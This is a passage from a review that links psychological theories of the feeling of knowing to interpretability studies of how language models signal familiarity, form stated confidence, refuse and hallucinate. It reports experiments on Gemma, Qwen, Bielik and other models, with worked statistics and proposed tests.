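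Participants could have partly retrieved the answers to the special problems, since they solved each one occasionally. But if every showing had prompted a partial retrieval, seeing a problem often should also have made people faster at answering it. Schunn and colleagues found no such effect once they accounted for answering and study time.

Paynter and colleagues later recorded electrical activity from the scalp during a similar task. Between 180 and 280 milliseconds after the problem appeared, brain responses when people were about to retrieve a correct answer already differed from those on calculation trials. This timing is consistent with a judgement made before retrieval, but timing alone cannot show what the judgement is based on.

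### How familiarity and accessibility may combine

Much of the priming evidence is less damaging to the accessibility view than it first appears. Priming the correct answer tests whether people detect that answer in memory, whereas Koriat holds that any retrieved material, right or wrong, contributes to the feeling of knowing. Priming the question may also bring more material to mind. In a 1993 study by Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim, people had a stronger feeling of knowing when a cue word had appeared in an earlier list. But as Koriat and Levy-Sadot point out, in one of those experiments people also gave more answers to the repeated cues, both correct and incorrect.

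Koriat and Levy-Sadot propose that people use both familiarity and the amount retrieved, but at different stages. Familiarity produces an early feeling of knowing and determines whether people search their memory at all. If they do, the amount that comes to mind adds to the feeling. If the question's subject is unfamiliar, they hardly search, so the amount they could have found makes little difference.

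Koriat asked Israeli participants which US state Yale University is in. Nobody gave the right answer, Connecticut, but 42 per cent gave a wrong one, naming nine different states between them. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognising the right state at 45 per cent, but only 8 per cent succeeded. When he asked another group about the College of William and Mary, nobody gave an answer, and their feeling of knowing was appropriately low. Both questions have the same fifty possible answers, but apparently only the familiar name prompted people to start going through them.

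For their own experiment, the researchers wrote 18 sets of four questions. Each set combined a familiar and an unfamiliar subject with a large and a small category of possible answers. One set asked who composed the music for "Swan Lake" and who choreographed it, then asked the same about a less familiar ballet, "The Legend of Joseph". In a preliminary study, students rated the familiar subjects 9.0 out of 10 on average and the unfamiliar ones 2.8. Given 40 seconds, they could list about seven members of the large categories, such as composers, but two of the small ones, such as choreographers.

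Forty new students tried to answer two questions from each set and rated their chance of choosing the right answer from four options, on a scale from 25 to 100.

| Subject of the question | Small category (choreographers) | Large category (composers) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar ("Swan Lake") | 43.3 | 55.0 | 11.7 |
| Unfamiliar ("The Legend of Joseph") | 31.8 | 34.2 | 2.4 |

Koriat and Levy-Sadot plot these four mean judgements on a graph, but their printed statistics also determine the values. When the same $n$ people complete two conditions, the difference $d$ between the means follows from the test statistic $F$ and its error term, MSE:

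$$d = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{MSE} \times F}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 48.52 \times 56.29}{40}} \approx 11.7$$

This is the effect of category size for familiar subjects. The same calculation gives 2.4 for unfamiliar subjects, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Familiarity raised the judgement by 11.6 points for small categories and 20.8 for large ones.

The students were more confident when the category was larger. This is surprising, because having more candidates should make people less sure of finding the right one, and experiments with memorised word lists have found that it does. For familiar subjects, the students chose the right answer 30.5 per cent of the time with large categories and 26.7 per cent with small ones, which was not a reliable difference.

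Correct recall followed the same pattern as confidence, so the students might have sensed which answers they had in memory. But the interaction between familiarity and category size also appeared in the eight sets where nobody recalled a correct answer.

The claim that familiarity acts first has less support. In a second experiment, 60 students decided whether they would be able to choose the right answer from two options, either as soon as they had read the question or after ten seconds. Students who decided immediately said yes to 47.6 per cent of questions with large categories and 34.6 per cent of those with small ones, although category size should hardly affect immediate decisions if accessibility acts only after a search. After ten seconds, the figures were 57.0 and 40.4 per cent. As the theory predicts, category size increased confidence mainly for familiar subjects in the delayed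 group but not in the immediate group. However, this difference between the groups was not reliable. The immediate decisions took 2.2 seconds on average, which may have been long enough for some students to start searching.

### Features for known names

A language model could judge familiarity by recognising a name in the question before it produces any of the answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break down a model's activations into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a sentiment.

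The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. For each feature $j$, they then compared how often it was active at the last token of a known name and of an unknown one:

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

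A feature that is active for every known name and no unknown one scores 1. To find a general feature rather than one for basketball players alone, they took each feature's lowest score across the four types of entity and chose the feature with the highest minimum. They found an "unknown" feature the same way. In the smaller model, the "known" feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the "unknown" feature was active for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

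These features also affected whether the model answered. Ferrando and colleagues tested the chat version of the model, which sometimes declines to answer because it lacks information, on 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature pushed refusals to almost 100 per cent, and preventing the model from using it greatly reduced them. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to make up facts about an invented basketball player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model.

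*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that promotes refusing to answer is active by default. When the model recognises a name, "known entity" features suppress that circuit and allow the model to answer.

Suppose a user asks which primary school a famous footballer attended. The question activates the model's default refusal, but the footballer's name appeared often in training, so it activates the "known entity" features. These suppress the refusal, so the model answers. If it has learned which school he attended, it can answer correctly. If it hasn't, it may name another school in his home town because that is the most probable continuation. For an unknown village footballer, the refusal would have stayed active and the model would have said that it didn't know.

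The model makes this mistake because it recognises the person, whereas the question is about one particular fact. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that hallucinations (made-up answers) often arise when such recognition wrongly suppresses the refusal circuit. On the familiarity view, people make the same mistake when recognising a well-known name leads them to think they know something about the person that they never learned.

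Ferrando and colleagues also found something like the gate Koriat and Levy-Sadot propose. In Gemma 2, later parts of the network collect facts associated with a name and carry them to the point where the answer begins. The "unknown" feature weakened this step, so an unfamiliar name can reduce retrieval as well as trigger a refusal.

Calling this cue familiarity requires some caution, because Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by whether the model could state facts about them. A name that passes this test is familiar and also gives the model plenty to retrieve, so the "known" feature could reflect either. One reason to favour familiarity is that the model processes text from left to right. In "When was the player Wilson Brown born?", a feature measured at "Brown" cannot depend on the word "born", so it cannot reflect a completed search for a date of birth.

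### Measuring familiarity before the answer

A model's recognition of a name could be all-or-nothing or vary with how often the name appeared in its training data. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested this with 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, chosen to cover the whole range of page views on Polish Wikipedia, and 240 invented ones. The twelve models came from four families. Bielik was developed for Polish, PLLuM consists of existing models trained further on Polish text, and Gemma-4 and Qwen3 are multilingual. Each model received a name with a question such as "Who is this person? Answer in one sentence". A probe then used the activations at the question's last token to estimate whether the entity was real.

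The results for the largest model in each family were:

| Model | Real versus invented (AUROC) | Correlation with page views | Refusals in 1,600 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.87 | 0.09 | 779 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0 |

The probes separated real from invented entities well in every model family. Some of this separation may come from the names' spelling, since a classifier that used only spelling reached an AUROC of 0.79. Among real entities, the probe's score rose clearly with popularity in Bielik, less so in PLLuM and hardly at all in Gemma-4 and Qwen3.

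Training on Polish text seems to explain much of the difference. The correlation rose from 0.10 in the model on which PLLuM-12B is based to 0.28 after further training, and from 0.19 to 0.36 for a smaller PLLuM model. Model size mattered much less, as an eightfold increase in parameters raised Qwen3's correlation only from 0.08 to 0.11. Polish page views may be a poor guide to the multilingual models' training data, so the low correlations do not rule out a graded sense of familiarity in those models.

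Brzezinka then changed the familiarity signal directly in Gemma-4-12B, the only one of these four models that ever refused. The experiment used 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. Brzezinka computed a "familiarity direction" by subtracting the average activations for the obscure and invented athletes from those for the well-known ones, then added it to or subtracted it from the activations at one layer while the model wrote its answer. Adding the direction cut the refusal rate on the obscure and invented athletes from 0.73 to 0.00, and the model fluently made up biographies for them. Subtracting it raised the refusal rate on the well-known athletes from 0.24 to 1.00. Random changes of the same size produced no refusals and garbled the output.

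This shows that the direction can control refusals, but not that the model normally relies on it. Brzezinka derived the direction from the same athletes used in the test and applied it throughout the answer, not only while the model processed the question. Without any intervention, the model's refusals on well-known athletes were concentrated among those with lower familiarity scores, but for obscure and invented athletes, the score hardly predicted which questions it refused.

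Refusals also depended on the kind of question. Gemma-4 declined 52 to 64 per cent of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3 per cent of questions about cities. The other three models never declined, although their activations separated real from invented entities about as well as Gemma-4's or better. A model can therefore have a familiarity signal that doesn't make it more cautious.

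Brzezinka also compared the probe with four detectors that need at least one answer before they give a score. Three use the model's activations during the answer, and the fourth is semantic entropy, calculated from five answers. The comparison ranks answers from most to least trusted, computes the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and averages these rates, so lower is better. All four detectors beat the probe on average across the models, scoring between 0.708 and 0.773 against the probe's 0.797.

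Most of that advantage comes from Gemma-4. The language model that graded the answers usually marked refusals as correct, which favours detectors that can take the refusal into account. On the other three models, which always answered, the probe averages 0.825 and semantic entropy 0.817, while the other three detectors do worse, at 0.862 to 0.895. For these models, the probe's score, available before the first word, is almost as useful for avoiding errors as semantic entropy, which compares five finished answers.

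## The self-evaluation view: confidence follows a check of the answer

On both the accessibility view and the familiarity view, people infer from indirect signs whether they know an answer. The psychologist J. T. Hart, who ran the first experiments on the feeling of knowing, had earlier proposed that a memory monitor detects stored answers directly. Koriat rejects this kind of monitor.

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, reported two experiments, with 22 and 16 people. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, credit Hart with introducing the usual procedure, in which people who fail to recall an answer judge whether they know it and then take a recognition test. Hart used general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. People predicted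 fairly accurately whether they would recognize the answer. Hart thought that monitoring memory in this way would save effort, because people could stop searching for an item that their memory does not contain and learn it instead.

Koriat compares the monitor to a computer's directory, which lists the files on a disk. A user can see from the directory whether a file exists without opening it. Similarly, a monitor could detect that an answer is stored without containing the answer.

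Researchers often took the accuracy of feelings of knowing as evidence for such a monitor, but Koriat points out that accessibility can explain this accuracy too. The judgements were also not very accurate. In the first experiment by Nelson and colleagues, with 32 students, gamma between the feeling of knowing and later recognition was only .29, partly because people can guess correctly on a recognition test or rule out the wrong options. They therefore also used a test without options, in which they flashed the missing answer on a screen for longer and longer until the student could read it. Students tended to need fewer flashes for answers they had felt they knew, but this relationship was weak too (gamma −.16).

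The usual procedure also assumed part of what it was meant to test. Koriat gives the example of asking for the name of the tiny principality between France and Spain. If someone answers "Andorra", the experimenter moves on, assuming that a person who is right knows they are right. If someone answers "Liechtenstein", the experimenter asks for a feeling-of-knowing judgment, which reveals that the answer was wrong.

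In Koriat's letter-string experiment, wrong letters that came to mind raised the feeling of knowing. This counts against Hart's monitor, because a monitor that works independently of retrieval should not be affected by wrong material the person retrieves. It does not count against a check that begins once the person has an answer to examine.

### One signal or two

In first-order accounts of decision-making, one signal determines both the answer and the confidence in it. In the second-order account that Fleming and Daw developed in 2017, a separate computation evaluates the answer and produces the confidence. The signals behind the answer and the confidence may be related, but they can conflict.

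*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. On the first-order account, a model's confidence is the probability it gives its answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.4. It answers "Sydney", with a confidence of 0.6. On the second-order account, the model evaluates "Sydney" after producing it, and this evaluation may favour "Canberra".

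Kumaran and colleagues argue that a purely first-order system cannot detect its own errors. This is true when there are only two possible answers, because the chosen one always has at least half the probability. But an open question has many possible answers, and the most probable may have a probability of only 0.3, so a first-order system could report that its answer is probably wrong. It still could not rate another answer above the one it chose.

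A second-order check examines an existing answer, whereas Hart's monitor detects a missing one. In both accounts, confidence depends on something other than the process that retrieves the answer.

### Where a model forms its confidence

Kumaran and colleagues looked for a second signal in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The model answered 7,858 trivia questions, 77.4 per cent of them correctly. The researchers then showed it each question with the answer it had given and asked it to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. Its stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

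They concentrated on the line break just after the answer and the prompt's final colon, after which the model states its confidence. The request for a rating comes between the two, so the model has not yet processed it at the line break. Changing the activations at the line break should therefore change the rating if the model forms its confidence automatically and stores it, but not if it works out its confidence only on request.

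The first experiment used steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations, as Brzezinka did for familiarity. The researchers computed the direction from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence answers. Stated confidence rose when they added the direction at the line break and fell when they subtracted it. The effect was greatest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

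In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the answer with an average of other answers so that the model could no longer assess it. Confidence fell from one of the highest classes to the lowest. They then restored the model's original activations at one position and one layer. Restoring those at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24 per cent of the lost confidence, while restoring those at the next token recovered none.

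To test whether the line break carried confidence in the answer or just the answer's content, the researchers swapped activations between questions. When they gave a high-confidence question the line-break activations from a low-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The opposite swap raised the rating. Both effects were larger than the disruption caused by swapping activations between two questions with similar confidence.

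The last set of interventions traced the route by blocking the flow of information from one part of the prompt to another. These interventions used a shorter prompt that asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Ratings changed | Layers with the greatest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Colon reading the question and answer | about 10% (same as control) | none |
| Line break reading the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |
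| Colon reading the line break | about 21% | 30–36 |

Information about confidence therefore passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon, but it also takes other routes. With the longer prompt, blocking every later token from reading the answer changed 70 per cent of ratings. Blocking all of them except the line break still changed 40 per cent.

The main results also held for a smaller Qwen model and for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Magistral Small, which reasons before answering, was a partial exception. Patching and swapping worked at its line break, but removing the information there made no difference, probably because the reasoning text also contained it.

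### Is the second signal about correctness?

To find out whether the stored signal was just answer probability, Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict stated confidence in two ways. One used only six measures of answer probability, such as the average over the answer's tokens and the lowest single value. The other added the activations at the line break. The difference is the share of variance that only the activations explain:

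$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{probability}}$$

The six measures together explained 10 per cent of the variance in stated confidence, and the activations explained a further 38 per cent. Steering and patching had no effect at the token just before the answer, where the model selects the answer's first word. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

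These results are good evidence for a second signal, but weaker evidence that it tracks correctness. The extra 38 per cent is variance in the model's stated confidence, not in its correctness. Average answer probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better (AUROC 0.75) than stated confidence did (0.71). If the extra information were mainly about correctness, we would expect stated confidence to do better. The steering experiment cannot settle this either, because both the high-confidence and the low-confidence answers came from questions that the model had answered correctly.

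A signal can carry more information than answer probability and still reflect only the amount retrieved, the ease of retrieval or familiarity. By the time the model reaches the line break, it has processed the whole question and answer. Its activations could reflect that both names are well known, that it has many facts about them available, or that the two often appear together. All three are true of "Sydney" as an answer to the question about Australia's capital. A model that evaluated its answer separately using these cues could therefore still be confident and wrong.

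One result does count against the simplest familiarity account. In an analysis with differently tuned probes, activations just before the answer explained about 20 per cent of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 75 per cent at the line break. If confidence depended only on how familiar the question was, activations before the answer should have explained most of the variance. The comparison doesn't rule out that confidence depends on how familiar the answer is, or on how strongly the model associates it with the question.

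### Catching mistakes

A check that tracks correctness should catch errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions, of which 75.5 per cent were correct, and asked whether each was correct. The model approved 98 per cent of its right answers but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones, so it missed most of its errors. Its rejections were still informative, since we calculate from these figures that roughly 84 per cent of the answers it rejected were wrong.

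The researchers summarise this ability with $d'$, which compares how often the model approves right and wrong answers:

$$d' = z(0.98) - z(0.68) \approx 2.05 - 0.47 = 1.58$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A $d'$ of zero means the model approves right and wrong answers equally often. Kumaran and colleagues report 1.67, and the small difference comes from rounding the percentages. When they gave the model wrong answers it had not produced, $d'$ rose to 2.57 for plausible ones and 5.08 for unrelated ones. The less plausible an error was, the more reliably the model rejected it. We would expect this if the model checks how well an answer fits the question, which is not the same as checking whether it is true.

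Among the wrong answers, answer probability did not predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.48). The model's earlier stated confidence predicted this much better (0.74), and a probe at the line break was better still (0.96). This is strong evidence that whether the model rejects an answer depends on a signal other than answer probability. Because every answer in this comparison was wrong, the probe's score measures how well it predicts rejection, not correctness.

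When the model then had a second attempt at each question, its accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 per cent. Among the wrong answers it changed, the probe predicted which changes would succeed with an AUROC of 0.61, while the best combination of stated confidence and answer probability reached 0.48, no better than guessing. This is more direct evidence that the line break carries information about what the model can get right, though 0.61 is only modestly better than guessing.

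Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, tested more directly whether confidence follows correctness. They asked two models with about three billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, factual questions and how confident they were in their answers. They then replaced each wrong answer with the correct one, left the rest of the prompt unchanged and measured confidence again. If the models were checking correctness, their confidence should have gone up. It rose in some cases, hardly moved in others and fell sharply in a third group.

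The third group consists of confident errors for which the correct answer seemed less convincing to the model than its own. On the accessibility view, this could happen when the wrong answer is well known and the right one obscure. Zhao and colleagues did not test that explanation, but used these cases to find the components that inflate stated confidence, most of which are in the middle and later layers. Adjusting ten of them reduced the calibration error on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in the Qwen model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the Llama model. This shows that the components influence stated confidence, but calibration can also improve if a model lowers its confidence on every answer, right or wrong.

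### Information that stated confidence leaves out

A model may also have a better internal signal of correctness than its stated confidence conveys. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested this on Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model from the same family as the one Kumaran and colleagues studied. Gemma 3 4B answered 57.2 per cent of 1,000 trivia questions correctly, but gave near-maximum confidence 97.7 per cent of the time. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, close to guessing. A simple measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens reached 0.701.

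Cacioli also trained probes on 2,000 other questions, using activations from the first, middle or last layer, taken either just before the answer or at its last token. All six versions predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs from 0.619 to 0.837. The activations therefore contained information about correctness that was missing from the model's stated confidence.

That information need not come from a check of the answer. Probes that use only activations from before the answer cannot rely on such a check, yet they still predict correctness better than stated confidence does. They may be detecting the kinds of question the model tends to get right, such as those about famous people.

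Cacioli also reports that when the model answered each of the 2,000 training questions ten times, it was right every time on 48.2 per cent of them and wrong every time on 36.5 per cent. So for most questions, the question alone is almost enough to predict whether the answer will be right. The best probe read the end of the answer, which may have helped, but a high AUROC alone cannot show how much.

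Psychologists have faced the same problem with people. *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986) compares a person's own feeling of knowing with two other predictors: other people's feeling of knowing and the general difficulty of the question. Only the person's own feeling of knowing can reflect what that person knows. A similar test for language models would check whether a probe predicts a model's errors better than how difficult other models find the same questions.

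*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by giving models both right and wrong answers to the same question. Its main source is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Because both answers share a question, a probe cannot use the question's topic or difficulty to identify the right one. No question appears in both the training and test data.

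Across 11 models, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. For four of the models, Cho and colleagues compared them with measures based on the models' output:

| Measure on TruthfulQA | AUROC in four models |
|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.44–0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55–0.60 |
| Probe | 0.80–0.94 |

Semantic entropy is at a disadvantage in this test because it gives one score per question and cannot rank one supplied answer above another. P(True) is a fairer comparison because the model evaluates each answer, but it did hardly better. On questions that invite misconceptions, the activations therefore distinguish right from wrong answers much better than P(True) does. But on three sets of more ordinary questions, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 in one of these models, about as well as a classifier based on its activations.

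The question cannot reveal whether an answer is correct here, but the answer's wording might, because popular myths may be phrased differently from accurate corrections. A probe could learn that difference instead of truth. Cho and colleagues ruled out some simple versions of this explanation. A probe that used only the answer's length scored 0.54, and one tested on reworded answers still scored 0.93.

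The probes did much worse on other kinds of questions. Those trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, which means they tended to rate wrong answers above right ones. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the information was present, but in a form the TruthfulQA probes could not use. A probe that had found a general signal for truth should have transferred better.

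Training on several datasets together raised the scores on new datasets to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five models with at least a billion parameters. This suggests that right answers to different kinds of question have something in common. It could be truth or a cue that usually accompanies truth, such as a strong association between question and answer.

The researchers also applied the probes to answers they had supplied, not ones the models had chosen. This matters for the self-evaluation view because a model's own errors are by definition answers it found probable. Cho and colleagues found that the signal has some influence on what models say. When they steered Qwen2-7B along the direction their probe had found, its error rate on 617 TruthfulQA questions ranged from 61 per cent at one extreme of steering to 52 per cent at the other. Random changes of the same size made little difference.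 However, they did not test whether stated confidence depends on this signal.

### Doubts about introspection

A model that reports its confidence accurately may still not be observing its own internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. First, the model must have privileged access, meaning that its report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could reconstruct from the input alone. Second, the model must represent something about those states, such as "I produced this answer by guessing", and not merely use them, as it does when deciding whether a film review is positive.

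Singh and colleagues then re-examined experiments that seemed to show introspection. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues, models learned from examples to predict labels that the researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input words alone, and these predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. When they made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always choosing the most common label. The models could therefore have learned the original labels from the text without access to their activations.

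In another experiment, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic found that Claude models could sometimes notice when researchers had injected a concept into their activations. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on four open-weight models and added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any injection. The models often reported an injection anyway, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual rather than a change to their internal states. Singh and colleagues cite a related argument by Lederman and Mahowald that models can detect that something is odd but can't identify the injected concept.

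None of these tasks required a model to give its confidence in an answer, so the results do not contradict those of Kumaran and colleagues. But they suggest testing whether a classifier that sees only the words of the question and answer can predict a model's stated confidence. If it can, the model may be judging the text much as an outsider would.

A model can also evaluate an answer without introspection in this strong sense. To check whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, it can retrieve what it has learned about Canberra, as it would for an answer someone else had given. The self-evaluation view requires only this kind of check, but the check depends on retrieval, so it is open to the errors Koriat describes. If most of what the model retrieves supports the wrong answer, the check will support that answer too.

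Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, measured how well models judge their knowledge without seeing an answer. They asked each trivia question in one conversation and asked in a separate one whether the model knew the answer. Before special training, which can raise the scores, Gemma 3 4B had a $d'$ of just 0.04. Three commercial models scored higher, with Gemini 3 Flash at 0.68, GPT 5.2 at 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.95. Park and colleagues caution that a model can also do well on these tests by using cues such as how difficult a question looks.

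Ranking the three models by simple agreement between the two conversations would have given a different order. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest agreement, as its claims to know or not know matched its performance on 90.7 per cent of questions. But it answered 92.7 per cent of questions correctly, so it would have scored higher by claiming to know every answer.

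## Where the three views predict different behaviour in language models

All three views can explain why a language model is confident about a fact it knows well, because the name in the question is familiar, plenty of material is available and the answer passes a check. To choose between the views, researchers need cases where some of these conditions hold and others don't. To test the accessibility view, they must also decide what counts as the amount retrieved.

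### What volume could mean in a model

Koriat could count the letters his students retrieved because they searched their memory and then reported what they found. A language model starts writing without a separate search. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, rewrite Nelson and Narens's theory of metamemory as an algorithm that monitors a search and decides when to stop it. They point out that current reasoning systems start generating without this monitoring. Researchers therefore need a substitute for the amount retrieved, and there are at least five candidates.

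The closest equivalent to Koriat's letter count is the number of facts a model can produce about an entity. Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by a similar count but included only correct facts. On the accessibility view, though, wrong facts should raise confidence too. If wrong facts count, the model must be free to leave gaps, as Koriat's students were. A model that never declines will supply a birthplace and a profession even for a person who doesn't exist, so every name will get the same count.

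Another candidate measure is how often the question's subject and the answer occur together in training text. Ni and colleagues estimate this by counting documents, which works for wrong answers as well as right ones. But each count covers only one answer. If a question about a painter's birthplace also leads the model to retrieve six other facts, the count misses them, so it may be closer to ease than to volume. The count can also be too coarse. When ChatGPT gave wrong birthplaces for basketball players, the median number of documents mentioning both the player and the wrong city was one.

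Researchers can also measure how strongly a name activates the model. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the norm of the activations at the name, $\lVert h \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}$, where $h_i$ are the individual activations. They cite earlier work showing that entities seen more often in training tended to have larger norms. However, the norm may only measure the model's familiarity with the name. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) gives a reason for caution, because statistics describing how activations spread out separated familiar from unfamiliar entities almost perfectly at every model size, but none of them tracked the model's reliability about familiar athletes. That reliability rose from 0 of 42 athletes to 19 as the models grew.

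Fu and colleagues used length of reasoning as their measure when they tested Koriat's idea. They had a model write out solutions to maths problems, cut each solution off at successive points and asked whether the model could solve the problem. The score moved towards 1 for some problems and towards 0 for others, instead of simply rising. But they had grouped the problems by the model's final judgement, so some movement towards that judgement was inevitable. Length also doesn't reflect content, since a paragraph of reasoning may establish the answer or show that the method fails. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026), suppressing particular short phrases changed models' confidence, and the phrases that raised it included "maybe".

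The amount of text in the prompt is the easiest candidate to vary, but the model reads this material instead of retrieving it. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure the effect of an added text $c$ on a question $q$ by comparing the probability of each answer $a$ with and without it:

$$\psi = \sum_a p(a \mid c, q) \log \frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

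Texts that mentioned the entity in the question generally had more effect than texts that didn't, so amount alone doesn't explain the effect. The score also rises when a text lowers the model's confidence. If a question has two possible answers and the added text cuts the probability of the more likely one from 0.9 to 0.5, the score is 0.51, even though the model now gives both answers equal probability.

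The count of freely reported facts is the best of these measures of volume. Co-occurrence has a narrower use in estimating how strongly one answer is tied to the question. Reasoning and prompt text are more useful as variables to manipulate than as measures, as long as researchers control what the text says.

### Four tests

The table treats each view separately and uses the strict form of the self-evaluation view, in which the model's check tracks correctness. If the check instead relies on whatever the model retrieves, the self-evaluation view mostly predicts the same behaviour as the accessibility view.

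| Test | Accessibility | Familiarity | Self-evaluation | Results that count against a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. With correctness and the fame of the question's subject fixed, does confidence rise with volume? | Yes | No | No | No rise: accessibility. A rise: familiarity and self-evaluation |
| 2. Where most available answers are wrong, does discrimination vanish or reverse? | Yes, AUROC is 0.5 or lower | AUROC is about 0.5, as on any set of equally familiar questions | No, AUROC stays well above 0.5 | AUROC well above 0.5: accessibility and familiarity. AUROC of 0.5 or lower: self-evaluation |
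| 3. Does uninformative text raise confidence? | Yes, if it adds material about the subject | Only if it repeats the question's terms | No | Added material has no effect: accessibility. It has an effect beyond repeating the terms: familiarity. Any rise: self-evaluation |
| 4. Among equally obscure entities, does confidence separate known facts from unknown ones? | Only if known facts bring more to mind | No | Yes | Separation at equal volume: accessibility. Any separation: familiarity. No separation: self-evaluation |

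Ni and colleagues provide a design for test 1. They look at wrong answers separately, which fixes correctness, and calculate how confidence correlates with one measure of popularity while holding the others constant. With a single control variable, this partial correlation is

$$r_{VJ \cdot F} = \frac{r_{VJ} - r_{VF}\, r_{JF}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{VF}^2)(1 - r_{JF}^2)}}$$

where $V$ is volume, $J$ is confidence and $F$ is the fame of the question's subject. Suppose, with made-up figures, that volume and confidence correlate at 0.50 and that each correlates with fame at 0.60. The partial correlation is then $(0.50 - 0.36)/0.64 \approx 0.22$, so familiarity could explain more than half of the apparent link.

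Test 2 needs questions that tend to prompt a wrong answer, such as the capital of Australia. Researchers must choose them without looking at the model's confidence, because collecting its most confident errors would guarantee poor discrimination.

Test 3 could use a question about where an obscure painter was born. One prompt could add a few empty sentences that repeat her name. Another could mention her name just as often but include facts irrelevant to her birthplace, such as her fondness for chess. A control prompt could add equally long text about the weather. On the familiarity view, both prompts with her name should raise confidence by the same amount, whereas on the accessibility view the one with the added facts should raise it more.

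The texts Du and colleagues used cannot settle this, because they state possible answers as well as mention entities. A test must also keep the wording of the model's answer the same, since Kim and Kang found that stated confidence in a correct answer changes with how the answer is worded.

Test 4 should compare facts of the same type. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) reports that models were more likely to answer questions about made-up subjects, where any definite answer is an invention, when the relation between subject and answer was linear. A relation is linear when one fixed formula roughly converts the model's representation of a subject into its representation of the answer. If most of the known facts in a test are birthplaces and most of the unknown ones are employers, confidence may differ between them for reasons unrelated to what the model knows.

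### Matching questions on accuracy

Comparing confidence on famous and obscure subjects cannot separate the effect of the amount retrieved from that of accuracy. A model could give every right answer a confidence of 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.6, however much it retrieved. If it got 80 of 100 questions right about famous people and 30 of 100 about obscure people, its mean confidence would be 0.84 and 0.69 respectively, a gap due entirely to accuracy. If it got 50 right in each set, both means would be 0.75.

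Koriat avoided this problem by matching his question sets on output-bound accuracy, which for a model that answers every question is the share it gets right. Koriat and Levy-Sadot matched their questions on difficulty for a similar reason. If people had felt surer about questions they also answered better, Hart's memory monitor could have explained the result.

Differences in accuracy can also hide an effect of popularity on confidence. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.45 when models chose little-known options to 0.03 when they chose well-known ones, while confidence hardly changed. Popularity may have raised confidence while the more frequent errors lowered it.

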